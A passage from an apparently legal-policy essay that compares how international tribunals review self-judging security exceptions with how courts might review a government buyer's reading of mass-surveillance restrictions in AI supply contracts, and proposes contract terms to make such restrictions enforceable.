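The March paper calls litigation over essential security "futile" because a ruling will not change a government's mind. Washington's conduct supports that prediction, but it is weaker evidence about review in general, since the United States also disabled the appeals system that would have made the rulings binding. WTO rulings can bring economic pressure as well as persuade. If members had adopted the steel reports, the complaining countries could eventually have obtained permission to raise tariffs on American goods, even if Washington rejected the reasoning.

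The Biden administration had proposed a similar interpretation in December 2024, but it let a country harmed by a security measure bring a "non-violation" complaint, which seeks compensation for lost trade benefits without alleging that anyone broke a rule. The state would still judge its own security interests but would compensate the countries it harmed, which fits the American delegate's 1947 remark about redress. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still accepts this remedy, because the March text leaves it out. Even if it does, a state could also block a non-violation ruling by appealing it to the defunct Appellate Body.

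A binding interpretation needs votes from three-quarters of WTO members, and so far they have not agreed to one. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the General Council made no decisions on reform at its October 2026 meeting.

Governments that support review also like to keep some discretion for themselves. In the 2019 case, the European Union argued that panels could fully review whether an emergency existed. In July 2026, while opposing Russia's request for a panel on the EU's carbon border levy, the EU (2026) told members that it had "effectively suspended" its WTO obligations toward Russia to protect its essential security interests. A panel would easily find an emergency, since Russia is at war with Ukraine. It might be less willing to accept a blanket suspension, because the Saudi panel had tested each measure separately. The EU defended the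 levy itself as an environmental measure that complies with WTO rules, not on security grounds.

The United States still files appeals in non-security cases, although the WTO's Appellate Body cannot hear them. In February 2026 it appealed a panel ruling on tax credits that had rejected its public morals defense, according to South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). On November 24, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that this was the 102nd such request and that the United States again refused. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals in the meantime, but this covers only disputes between participants, and the United States has not joined. In October, members also held an information session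 on making panel reports final, which could stop losing states from escaping rulings by appealing.

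## How have other international tribunals reviewed a state that judges for itself?

More than thirty years before a trade panel first interpreted Article XXI, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, had to decide who judges what a state's security requires. Investment tribunals, which usually consist of three arbitrators, have since faced the same question. They hear claims by foreign investors under treaties that promise them fair treatment and, unlike WTO panels, can order a state to pay for past losses. How closely these bodies review a state has depended largely on the treaty's wording.

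### "Necessary" measures

In May 1985 the United States banned trade with Nicaragua, having earlier mined its harbors and attacked its oil installations. A 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that it could itself decide whether a measure qualified. It pointed out that the GATT already protected action that a state "considers necessary", while the 1956 treaty referred simply to necessary measures.

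The Court found that nothing in the treaty could justify the mining and the attacks. The embargo was a harder question because President Reagan had formally declared Nicaragua's policies a threat to national security. But his government had been criticizing the same policies for about four years. The Court saw no evidence that the policies had become a threat to essential security interests in May 1985, so it could not find the embargo necessary. The United States had withdrawn from the case by then and did not argue the point.

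The ICJ used the same approach in *Oil Platforms* (2003). In 1987 and 1988 the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The United States relied on a similar clause in a 1955 treaty with Iran and asked for "a measure of discretion" in applying it. The Court refused because it read the clause together with the law of self-defense, which sets a strict and objective test of necessity. It found the attacks unnecessary, noting that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, and that the Navy had attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity". The Court still awarded Iran nothing, because it also found that the attacks had not interrupted any trade the treaty protected.

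In both cases the Court compared the security claim with what the United States had said and done beforehand. The United States responded by changing its treaties. The next generation protected measures that a state "considers necessary", according to *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024), an award by a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes.

### Argentina's crisis

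The 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina still had the older wording. Article XI allowed measures "necessary" for public order or for a party's essential security interests. At the end of 2001 Argentina's economy collapsed amid riots, and the country had five presidents in two weeks. In January 2002 the government ended the peso's fixed link to the dollar and stopped gas companies from charging tariffs calculated in dollars. American investors in those companies claimed compensation. Argentina argued that Article XI excused its measures and that it could judge for itself whether they were necessary.

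The tribunals rejected the second argument because the clause had no self-judging words. They then disagreed about whether the measures were necessary.

| Award | Investor's business | Result of Argentina's plea | What happened on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | Gas transport | Failed; Argentina owed about $133 million | A committee criticized the reasoning but let this part stand |
| LG&E (2006) | Gas distribution | Succeeded for the period from December 2001 to April 2003 | No annulment |
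| Sempra (2007) | Gas distribution | Failed; Argentina owed about $128 million | A committee annulled the award in 2010 |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | Insurance | Succeeded on most claims; Argentina owed about $2.8 million | A committee let the award stand |

The CMS and Sempra tribunals read into the treaty the much stricter necessity rule from general international law. Under that rule, a state may plead necessity only if breaking its obligation is "the only way" to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and only if it did not contribute to the situation. An economic crisis rarely meets those conditions, because economists can nearly always name another policy the government could have tried, and the government's earlier policies have usually contributed to the crisis.

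The LG&E tribunal was far more sympathetic to Argentina. It wrote that when a state's economic foundation is under siege, the problem "can equal that of any military invasion". The Continental tribunal allowed Argentina a margin of appreciation, or some room to choose between reasonable responses. The arbitrator Francisco Rezek sat on both the CMS and LG&E tribunals and joined both decisions, which were issued less than a year and a half apart.

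The committees that review awards at the World Bank's center can annul them only on narrow grounds. The committee in the CMS case explained that the tribunal had confused two rules. If Article XI applies, the state has not broken the treaty, whereas the general plea of necessity excuses a state that has. The committee still left the ruling on necessity in place because it had no power to correct an ordinary mistake of law. The Sempra committee annulled the whole award for much the same mistake.

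Objective review therefore did not make the outcome predictable. When a state cannot judge necessity for itself, the outcome still depends on how strictly the arbitrators in its case interpret the word.

### Djibouti v. France

Bernard Borrel, a French judge working as an adviser in Djibouti, died there in 1995. In November 2004 Djibouti opened a murder investigation and asked France for its file on the case. A 1986 convention required the two countries to help each other with criminal investigations, but either could refuse a request if it "considers" that compliance would probably harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

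On January 27, 2005, a senior official in the French justice ministry wrote to Djibouti's ambassador that he had asked for all steps to be taken to send a copy of the file by the end of February. Twelve days later Sophie Clément, the investigating judge in Paris, refused to send it. She wrote that the file contained declassified intelligence documents that French law reserved for French judges, and that sending it would endanger France's fundamental interests and its agents.

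In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the International Court of Justice accepted that the convention gave France "a very considerable discretion" but held that France had to use it in good faith. The Court found that Clément's reasons were among those the convention allowed and that she had the authority under French law to decide. It did not examine whether releasing the file would have harmed France.

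It also did not hold the ministry's letter against France. The official had described steps already under way and could not have promised the result, because only an investigating judge could decide.

The weakest part of Clément's decision was that she did not explain why she could not send the file with the secret documents removed or blacked out. France gave a reason only during the litigation, saying that she had used some 25 intelligence notes and that their contents ran through the whole file. The Court noted the missing explanation but upheld her decision. Her decision might have fared worse under the English test in *Braganza*, where a court considers whether the decision-maker took the relevant matters into account, because sending part of a file is a fairly obvious option.

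France lost on a separate article, which required a state to give reasons for any refusal. Its ambassador had written to Djibouti's foreign minister on June 6, 2005, that France was "not in a position to comply with this request", and gave no reason. France said the justice ministry had sent an earlier letter citing the security exception, but could not prove it. The Court added that citing the exception alone would not have been enough and that "some brief further explanation was called for". An explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith, and may let the other state change its request to avoid the problem. The Court also rejected France's argument that Djibouti had since learned the reasons from the court papers, because a state does not meet a duty to give reasons by revealing them in litigation long afterwards.

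The International Court of Justice found that France had violated its duty to give reasons, but held that this duty was independent of the right to refuse, so France could still rely on the exception and keep the file. Djibouti received no remedy beyond the finding of a violation, which the Court regarded as "appropriate satisfaction", according to its press release on the judgment, *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008).

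The duty to give reasons came from the text of the convention. A state that signs a self-judging clause in a treaty that does not require reasons might owe less explanation, but would find it harder to prove its good faith if challenged. *Declaration of Judge Keith* bases a broader duty on good faith itself. It quotes an earlier ICJ judgment under which parties must apply a treaty "in a reasonable way" and so that "its purpose can be realized".

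### "Shall find that the exception applies"

Some states have tried to exclude even good-faith review. The trade agreement the United States and Colombia signed in 2006 protects measures that a party "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. A footnote adds that if a party invokes the exception in an arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

The footnote mattered in a claim by Angel Seda, an American hotel developer, and his partners. They were building the Meritage, a hotel and apartment complex near Medellín. Before buying the land, they commissioned a title study and asked the Attorney General's Office whether the land was under investigation. In 2016 prosecutors seized the land under a law that lets the state take property connected with crime. A company belonging to Iván López Vanegas, a convicted drug trafficker, had owned it until 2004, and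 it went through at least ten transactions over the next three years. The investors began arbitration in 2019, seeking more than $255 million.

Colombia first invoked the security exception in its last written submission before the first hearing, in February 2022. It eventually argued that the tribunal had to dismiss the case without examining the exception. The United States, which took part in the case but was not being sued, agreed. Its representative told the tribunal that only the two governments could make sure a party invoked the exception in good faith. When the tribunal asked what an investor could do about an arbitrary invocation, she had no "specific process or avenue in mind" but said the investor could turn to its own government.

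The ICSID tribunal accepted that the clause was self-judging but not that it excluded review. It reasoned that the words "shall find" still require a tribunal to make a finding, so the exception does not take effect automatically. It also compared the footnote with the clearer wording of a 2005 agreement between Singapore and India, which makes security decisions "non-justiciable", meaning that no tribunal may review their merits. Colombia had accepted the same word in a 2009 declaration with India. The tribunal said that states may generally exclude review in this way but must do so explicitly.

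Colombia and the United States argued that their shared view of the footnote should settle its meaning. The tribunal answered that their positions were similar but not identical, and that Colombia's had changed during the case. It also worried that letting two governments agree on an interpretation after a claim had begun might be unfair to the investors. The negotiating record supported the American reading, because a US official had said that invoking the exception was "not subject to court review". But the tribunal considered this conclusive evidence of only one government's intention.

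The tribunal's treatment of the footnote is not very convincing. "Shall find that the exception applies" leaves only one possible finding, yet the tribunal applied the same good-faith review it would probably have applied without the footnote. The tribunal's best argument is that the footnote begins with "for greater certainty", which suggests the parties were clarifying the clause rather than adding to it. Colombia had also shown that it knew how to exclude review in plain words. A government that wants no review at all can copy the word "non-justiciable" from the Indian agreements, and this award suggests that a tribunal would respect it.

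The investors mainly argued that the exception let Colombia keep its measure but still required it to pay for the damage. The tribunal rejected this too. If the exception applies, the state has not broken the treaty and owes no compensation under it.

### How the Seda tribunal tested good faith

The tribunal asked whether fighting organized crime could be an essential security interest and whether the seizure was plausibly connected to that interest. It readily accepted that fighting organized crime could be one, given Colombia's history.

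The investors objected that Colombia had originally described the seizure as serving "a legitimate public welfare objective" and had relabeled it as a security measure when that suited its defense. The tribunal said it could not comment on Colombia's tactics. It accepted that criminal investigations develop over time and that new evidence about the land might have raised new concerns. The forfeiture law had also targeted the proceeds of drug trafficking from the start, so Colombia had not invented the underlying interest for the arbitration.

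Colombian law protects people who buy tainted property in good faith, and the investors said they had done so. The tribunal replied that if their good faith had been undisputed, Colombia might have had to explain why the protection did not matter. But it was disputed, and the question was pending before the Colombian courts, so the tribunal did not rule on it.

The test for the connection was easy to pass. The tribunal said it would have struggled to see a connection only if the seizure had been entirely separate from the fight against organized crime in place, time and the people involved. Colombia did not have to show that seizing the land was the best way to fight crime, or even a particularly good one. The investors complained that the authorities had taken no action against the money the alleged criminals had made from the land, but the tribunal considered this irrelevant.

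On June 27, 2024, the tribunal dismissed the claims. It did not find that the investors had done anything wrong, and it left them free to seek compensation in Colombia. It made each side pay its own lawyers and half the costs of the arbitration, partly because some of the expense might have been avoided if Colombia had invoked the exception earlier. The investors then applied for annulment. A notice on ICSID's website, *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia*, scheduled a hearing for May 4 and 5, 2026. It is unclear whether the annulment committee has decided.

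### The Devas satellites

In January 2005 Devas Multimedia, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, signed a contract with Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. Devas would lease part of the S-band, a range of radio frequencies, on two Indian satellites for a nationwide multimedia service. In February 2011 the Indian government decided to keep the frequencies for national needs, including those of the armed forces as well as railways and other public services. Antrix then ended the contract. *Sovereign immunity and the enforcement of investor-state arbitration awards* (2025) counts three concluded arbitrations over the cancellation, one by Devas against Antrix and two by foreign shareholders against India.

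The two cases against India concerned the same government decision under different treaties, neither of which was self-judging. India's treaty with Mauritius protected action "directed to" the protection of essential security interests, while its treaty with Germany protected restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for that purpose.

The tribunal in *CC/Devas v. India* (2016) applied the Mauritian treaty. It wrote that arbitrators may not judge national security "as on any other factual dispute" and that an investor who challenges a state's national security decision "faces a heavy burden of proof". The investor might meet that burden by showing bad faith, a lack of authority, or measures unrelated to essential security. A majority found that India had reserved 60 percent of the frequencies for military and paramilitary use, which the exception covered, and that India had to compensate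 the shareholders for the other 40 percent.

In *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2017), under the German treaty, the tribunal also said it would give India some deference and would not require it to prove that cancellation was the only way to protect its security. But it warned that unlimited deference would make the treaty's protections "wholly nugatory", and it rejected the defense entirely because India had not shown that cancelling the project was necessary for its security.

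The wording explains at least part of the difference. A tribunal that asks what a measure was directed to can separate the military aim from the civilian ones and excuse the military part. If it asks whether the measure was necessary, the civilian aims count against the state, because they suggest the government had reasons other than security for cancelling everything.

The shareholders have found it hard to collect on their two awards under the Mauritian treaty, which total more than €195 million. They tried to enforce them in England, but on June 24, 2026, the Court of Appeal ruled for India. It held that a state does not give up its immunity from the English courts merely by joining the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing arbitral awards. Morrison Foerster's *English Court of Appeal Confirms* notes that the High Court of Australia had recently reached the same view in another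 case against India. WilmerHale's *Enforcement of Awards Against Sovereigns* (2026) contrasts this with awards from the World Bank's center, whose convention India has never joined. The UK Supreme Court held in 2026 that states that have joined that convention cannot use immunity from suit to resist enforcement of the center's awards.

In September 2015 a commercial tribunal ordered Antrix to pay Devas $562.5 million for wrongfully ending the contract. In November 2020 India's Supreme Court suspended enforcement of the award, relying on a retroactive change to the arbitration law that had passed the same day, according to Chambers. In May 2021 an Indian company tribunal ordered the liquidation of Devas for fraud, partly to stop it from enforcing the award, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in January 2022. The Delhi High Court later set the award aside because it suffered from "patent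 illegalities and fraud", according to ThePrint's *Antrix-Devas deal*.

Courts outside India have not automatically followed the Indian annulment of the award. On March 6, 2026, the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Antrix's challenge, which leaves the award enforceable in the Netherlands, according to Aceris Law's *Devas v. Antrix* (2026). The US Supreme Court revived the American case in June 2025, and in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that American courts have jurisdiction over Antrix, even though the Indian government owns it and the dispute has no commercial link to the United States (Free Press Journal's *US appeals court upholds $562.5 million award against Antrix, ISRO's commercial arm*). Hindustan Times' *Devas-Antrix case* (2026) reports that the ruling kept a $1.2 billion judgment in place but left a lower court to decide how the Indian annulment affects it. By then the claim,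 with interest, had passed $2 billion, according to Business Standard's *US court upholds Devas award enforcement against Antrix; claim tops $2 bn* (2026).

In 2022 the Mauritian shareholders began a fourth arbitration, a treaty claim over India's efforts to defeat the award against Antrix. It was still pending in 2025.

### What good faith requires

Tribunals rarely examine a state's honesty directly, because most of the evidence about a government's motives is in its own files. Instead, they look at the state's reasons, its consistency, and the link between the measure and the interest it is meant to protect.

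A state has to give reasons at some point, but tribunals have accepted late ones. France did not explain why it could not send part of the Borrel file until after Djibouti had sued, and Colombia identified its security interest more than five years after seizing the land. Both explanations succeeded, although a late explanation is easier to construct around the facts, which might be a reason to trust it less. France lost on the duty to notify Djibouti of its reasons but could still rely on the exception.

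Tribunals have given a state's consistency less weight under good-faith review than under objective review. In *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*, the earlier conduct of the United States helped defeat its claim of necessity. Colombia's change of label did not defeat its defense, because the tribunal needed only a believable account of how Colombia's view had developed. The WTO panel in the Russian transit case said that a state may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest, but did not find that Russia had done so.

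A self-judging defense has clearly failed on only one of these requirements, the plausible link. This happened in the WTO dispute over Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, where the panel could rule against Saudi Arabia without calling it dishonest.

None of the tribunals in these cases found that a state had invoked its security in bad faith. Some of the states may have been sincere, but the burden of proof also helps them. In *Certain German Interests in Polish Upper Silesia* (1926), which the ICJ cited in the Djibouti case, the ICJ's predecessor held that a court cannot presume that a state has misused a right, and that whoever alleges misuse must prove it. An investor or another state can seldom prove it without internal documents like the Provident memo that came to light in the American disability cases.

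## Would good-faith review catch a misreading of an AI restriction?

Tribunals rarely reject a security claim under good-faith review, so an AI supplier facing the same kind of review could expect to lose most disputes. The supplier's chances would depend heavily on how the restriction is worded.

In the location-data example, an agency bought phone location records from a broker and had a model turn them into profiles of several million people. The agency's contract bars "mass surveillance of Americans", but the agency says purchased data is not surveillance. The Department reportedly hoped to use Claude to analyze more than location records. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* cites a report in The Atlantic that the data included Americans' card payments, search histories and chatbot questions, which the Department could cross-reference.

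If the supplier finds out about the profiles and a judge hears the case, the result depends on how much the contract leaves to the agency. Many suppliers would never get that far.

### Five standards of review

If the contract makes the agency's decision final, the agency only has to show that it made one. Under *Wunderlich*, the 1951 dam case, the supplier could still win by proving that officials knew their reading was false. If the contract copied the word "non-justiciable" from India's treaties, even that proof might not help. The agency would win here because nothing in the example suggests that its officials are lying.

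Suppose the contract bars "any use which the agency considers to be mass surveillance", and the judge borrows the good-faith test from the WTO's Russian transit case. Under that test, the agency must give a plausible reason for its view. An agency that buys Americans' phone location data could say this isn't mass surveillance because anyone can buy the data. Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data* quotes a 2022 report for the Director of National Intelligence, which noted that such information "on millions of Americans is openly for sale to the general public". Agencies have relied on that point for years, so a judge would hesitate to call it implausible.

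A different reason might fail good-faith review. Nextgov reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) read the *Carpenter* decision as covering only location data about specific individuals, not data bought in bulk. That reading might justify storing the records, but it can't justify the profiles, because the agency used the model to turn bulk records into information about individuals. If the agency had no other reason, it could lose, as Saudi Arabia did in the dispute over the pirate broadcaster.

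But the agency needs only one reason that holds up, as France did in the Djibouti case. Schill and Briese warn that a state can win by citing a legitimate reason that was not its main motive. So the agency very probably wins here too. The LG&E tribunal, in one of the Argentine gas cases, suggested that good-faith review would "not significantly differ" from its own full analysis, but it was speculating about a clause it did not have to apply. The tribunals that later applied such clauses have been much less strict.

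The English test from *Braganza*, which requires honest and rational decision-making, gives the supplier a better chance because it examines how the agency reached its view. The agency would have to show that someone with authority asked whether the profiles were mass surveillance and considered what they reveal. Its files may not show this. At DIA, the general counsel, an oversight office and senior leaders had to approve any search of the American location data, according to Biometric Update. Such approvals probably deal with whether the law and the agency's own rules allow a search, but a contract can forbid a search that both allow.

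The supplier could also point to options the agency ignored. Judge Keith, writing separately in the Djibouti case, found that the French investigating judge had not complied with the treaty, partly because she never considered sending only part of the file. Schill and Briese note that the French defense ministry had already said it did not oppose partial disclosure. DIA kept American location points separate, so this agency could presumably have left most Americans out of the analysis. The agency has a weak case if nobody discussed doing so, but it probably wins if its file shows careful reasoning. Even if it loses, it may be able to reconsider the question properly and reach the same answer.

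A contract could copy the structure of the trade exception, for example by forbidding mass surveillance of Americans except where the agency considers it necessary during an authorized investigation of a foreign intelligence target. The agency would decide what was necessary, but a judge would determine objectively whether there was such an investigation. OpenAI's contract refers to Department directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose", which could support a condition of this kind.

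The agency would need a document, dated before it ran the model, that opened an investigation and named a target. It has so far relied only on having bought the data, so it loses even if it was sincere. If it really was investigating a foreign spy ring, it probably wins, because it could judge for itself whether it needed millions of profiles to find a few spies. It might also try to treat all counterintelligence as one permanent investigation, but a judge applying objective review can reject that, as the appeals court did in the phone records case.

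If the contract bans "mass surveillance of Americans" and does not say who decides what that means, the court interprets the words itself. The supplier still has to prove a breach, but a sincere and plausible reading is no longer enough for the agency to win. Both sides have decent arguments about the ordinary meaning of "surveillance", so the negotiations may matter. A buyer that asks for permission to process commercial location data, as Michael reportedly did, and then signs a plain ban without getting it will have trouble arguing that the ban never covered the data. It could reply that it asked only to avoid a later dispute.

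The government's own statements could help either side. OpenAI reported that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* inferred from Hegseth's demand for "any lawful purpose" that the government thinks such surveillance is sometimes legal. Both could be right if the Department uses "mass surveillance" only for what the law already forbids, but such a ban would add very little to the law. The supplier could respond by citing the 2022 intelligence report, which described the purchased records as the same type of information that police generally need a warrant to obtain. The report also warned that agencies could use such data to identify everyone at a protest. The supplier seems to have a slight advantage.

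If the ban refers to existing law instead of using ordinary words, it also matters which date's law applies. OpenAI says it meant the law at signing, but *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that a US court would apply the law in force when the buyer acts. That reading would help the supplier if the Supreme Court later extended *Carpenter* to purchased data.

### Adding a memo or a definition

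Suppose the supplier obtains a memo in which the official in charge wrote, before the first purchase, that buying the records would give the agency the surveillance its contract prohibits. The official did not believe the agency's stated reading, so the agency fails any test that requires honesty, including the one in *Wunderlich*. The memo matters less when the court interprets the words for itself, because one official's opinion does not determine their meaning. It would still be unhelpful to the agency as evidence of how it understood them.

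Most memos would be less helpful. An official might write only that the agency wants to know where these people go and whom they meet. That would show the aim, but the official may have sincerely believed the contract allowed it. Russia won the transit case despite good evidence of an economic motive.

Now suppose there is no memo, but the contract defines surveillance to include the use of purchased data. OpenAI's March 2 wording does this, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported at the time that the parties had not yet signed it. The agency then can't plausibly say that purchased data falls outside the ban. It probably loses even under good-faith review, unless the clause also has qualifiers like OpenAI's "intentionally" and "deliberate".

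| Standard | Original facts | With the memo | With the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's word is final | Agency wins | Supplier wins only if the court makes an exception for fraud | Agency wins |
| Good faith and plausibility | Agency very probably wins | Supplier wins | Supplier probably wins |
| Honest and rational decision-making | Depends on the agency's file | Supplier wins | Supplier probably wins |
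| Objective review of a defined condition | Supplier wins unless there was an authorized investigation | Same, though the memo may suggest that an investigation was a pretext | Same |
| Fresh interpretation by a court | Close, with a slight advantage to the supplier | Supplier probably wins | Supplier wins |

Good-faith review can therefore catch a misreading when the contract is too clear for anyone to honestly read it that way, but it will rarely catch an honest misreading of a vague term. The definition is also more useful to the supplier than the memo, because the supplier has the definition from the day it signs and may never find the memo.

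### Why states accept self-judging clauses

States accept these clauses deliberately. Eichberger (2024), in *Self-judgment in international law*, emphasizes the flexibility they give states when political or economic pressure becomes too great. Without this flexibility, some states would refuse to sign, and others would sign and then openly break the treaty in a crisis.

In *The Self-Judging WTO Security Exception*, Alford (2012) asked why states so rarely abused an exception that seemed to let them escape almost any trade obligation. He suggested that they feared sanctions, regarded the rule as legitimate, or saw that restraint served their own interests. WTO rules also gave them other lawful ways to pursue national goals, so they seldom needed the exception. Alford wrote before the American steel duties of 2018, and the record has been worse since. But his explanation still fits the earlier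 decades, and it suggests that a self-judging promise can work without much review if the parties have their own reasons to keep it.

Some of this applies to AI contracts. A supplier may accept a weak restriction because the buyer would otherwise sign none, and a buyer that wants good models in future has some reason not to abuse it. Tillipman analyzes how OpenAI's terms leave interpretation to the government, but she does not draw on treaties. Eichberger observes that even international lawyers have mostly studied self-judging provisions one field at a time.

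Both areas of law draw on the rules that domestic courts use to control officials' discretion. Schill and Briese propose that tribunals take the content of good-faith review from those rules, much as Lady Hale did for contracts in *Braganza*. It would not be very unusual, then, for a judge reviewing an AI contract to borrow from either area. It is harder to say whether review would work as well when the facts are so different.

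### Where AI contracts differ from treaties

Governments publish their tariffs, and a transit ban becomes known as soon as it stops a truck at the border, but an agency can use a model on a classified network for years without the supplier noticing. Secrecy also makes cases that reach court harder to decide. The panel in the Russian case could confirm the emergency from public sources, but a judge reviewing a secret use of AI would have little outside evidence.

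The parties' incentives differ too. A state that stretches the security exception has to expect other states to stretch it against its own exporters, and several countries answered the American metal duties with duties of their own. A supplier will never get to interpret the same restriction against the Department. If the Department reads a term too narrowly, it mainly risks its suppliers' goodwill, and it may be able to replace an unhappy supplier. Repeated dealings could restrain it a little. OpenAI says the Department plans a working group with leading AI companies and cloud providers, where suppliers might raise a questionable reading together. But after what happened to Anthropic, they may be reluctant to complain.

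A treaty exception also places the burden of proof differently from a restriction whose scope the buyer decides. A state that relies on the security exception is defending a measure that would otherwise break the treaty, so it normally has to show that the exception's conditions are met. An agency that reads a ban narrowly claims to have complied, so the supplier has to prove a breach. The agency also makes these judgments far more often. A state may invoke its security exception a few times in a decade, while any new task for the model can raise the question of whether the ban applies.

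This difference helps the supplier in one respect. Judges have good reason to defer to the government on whether closing a border makes a country safer, because they know little about the question. They know much more about interpreting contracts, and an agency has no special expertise in what the word "surveillance" means. If the clause leaves doubt about who decides, a judge has less reason to resolve it in the agency's favor.

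An Other Transaction agreement may not say who hears disputes, but the supplier could probably still sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and the US government ordinarily pays the judgments that its own courts enter against it. WTO members can bring a dispute to a panel without the other side's permission, but the United States appealed its defeats there to a tribunal that had no members, so the appeals could not be heard. A supplier with a good case may therefore find it harder than a WTO member would to get a hearing, but easier to collect what it wins.

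### What system logs could prove

Using a model can leave much better evidence than a tariff decision does. An analyst who wants a model to build profiles has to tell it what to do, often in plain language. If the analyst asked in a prompt for each phone owner's church and employer, the agency will have trouble claiming that the profiles were an accident. Judges reviewing good faith have often had to rely on explanations that governments gave only after being sued. Prompts are written at the time of use, so a judge could compare them with the agency's later account.

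According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed Claude model does not change on its own. An expert with the prompts, the data and the same version of the model could rerun the task and see roughly what the agency received, which nobody can do with a government's decision to close a border.

Anthropic, however, cannot see the Department's prompts, so it would need another reason to suspect a breach before it could ask a court for them. The government might then refuse to produce them by claiming they contain state secrets. If OpenAI's classifiers work as it describes, it is better placed because it would hold some of the evidence itself.

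The records may also be incomplete, as the Navy's were in the Bitmanagement case. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, describes an official finding that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting, what types, or what they were doing with it. An agency with such poor records might still win under a plausibility test by offering a believable reason in court, but under the English test it would struggle to show that anyone had considered the restriction.

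## Which terms make a restriction hold when the buyer reads it first?

A supplier can't stop the Department from interpreting a restriction first, but the parties can agree on terms that leave less room for a convenient interpretation or that bring in someone else sooner. Each of these terms has a drawback for the buyer and a likely way of failing.

| Term | Power it moves | Cost to the buyer | Likely failure |
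|---|---|---|---|
| Definition tied to observable facts | Leaves the first reader less to decide, and helps the supplier's reading prevail | Forbids some harmless uses nobody foresaw | The buyer works just outside the definition |
| Written reasons before a doubtful use | Shows a later judge what the buyer believed | A lawyer's time, and a record that may embarrass it | Officials copy the same paragraph into every file |
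| Notice before a new kind of use | Tells the supplier the facts in advance | Delay, and one more party who knows the plan | The buyer says the use is not new |
| Logs and cleared auditors | Knowledge of the facts | Exposes how the agency works | The work moves to a system without logs |
| Cleared neutral with a deadline | Whose reading prevails | An outsider can rule against a current program | The buyer withholds facts or a clearance |
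| Safeguards run by the supplier | The first reading, and a consequence | Some refusals will be mistakes | A filter cannot see purpose or legal authority |
| Suspension and termination | A consequence | It may lose the tool | The supplier acts too late or is afraid to act |
| Statute | Limits the buyer whatever a supplier signs | Less flexibility under every contract at once | The executive branch reads the statute first too |

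### Definitions that someone can check

"Mass surveillance" is hard to apply because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the label. A definition works better if it names acts that would appear in a prompt, an output or a data set. A clause for the location-data case might read:

> *Illustration:* The Department shall not use the System to link records about more than 500 people located in the United States in order to infer anyone's identity, home, employer or associates, unless a court order covers the records. This applies however the Department obtained the records and whatever its purpose. Separate batches count together toward the 500-person limit.

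The agency in that example would have little left to argue about, because it told the model to do exactly this to several million people. Without the last sentence of the clause, the agency could process 500 people at a time.

The sample protects people according to where they are. OpenAI's March wording protects "U.S. persons and nationals", which, as *On AI Red Lines* points out, leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners in the country legally but temporarily. Citizenship is also harder to check than location. A location record shows where a phone was but not its owner's citizenship, so an agency could say it did not know whom it was profiling.

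A clause like this will forbid some uses that nobody objects to. For example, an agency that wanted to match phones to missing people after a hurricane would have to ask for an exception. The Department would surely want another for counterintelligence. Every exception gives the Department something new to interpret, but it is still much easier to check for "a written authorization, dated before the search, that names the target" than for "mass surveillance".

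Tillipman suggests fixing the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's terms by either defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or requiring a procedure when they occur. Under such a procedure, an analyst who received an unrequested profile of an American while studying a foreign network might have to report and delete it, but receiving it would not by itself put the Department in breach.

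This approach is harder to apply to weapons. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* describes a "five-second rule" proposed by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, meant to give human operators at least a few seconds to think. Software can record the delay but not whether the operator thought about the target. A ship under missile attack also may not have five seconds to spare.

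### Written reasons and advance notice

A duty to write down reasons adds very little work for the buyer. Before a use that came close to a restriction, an official would record what the agency planned to do and why the contract allowed it. The Department already has a similar duty to Congress. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Department to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must explain the reason for the waiver, the system it covers and how long it will last.

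A duty to give reasons is weak on its own. France broke one in the Djibouti case and still did not have to hand over its file. A contract could penalize an agency that has no reasons dated before the use by making it prove that the contract allowed the use, instead of making the supplier prove that it didn't. That seems fair, because only the agency knows why it acted. Officials might respond with standard phrases, but a judge applying the English test from *Braganza* would probably not accept a copied paragraph as proof that anyone had considered the question.

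*On AI Red Lines* prefers procedural limits to ones that refer to existing law. Its author would give companies a chance to review novel uses and to withdraw their product from bad ones. The obvious difficulty is that the buyer decides what is novel, and an agency with permission for "intelligence analysis" may never admit to doing anything new. It would help to tie the notice to an event that the Department has to record anyway. According to Basumallik and colleagues, section 1533 of the same act requires a Department team to develop processes for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish its assessment framework and governance structure. A clause could build on that process:

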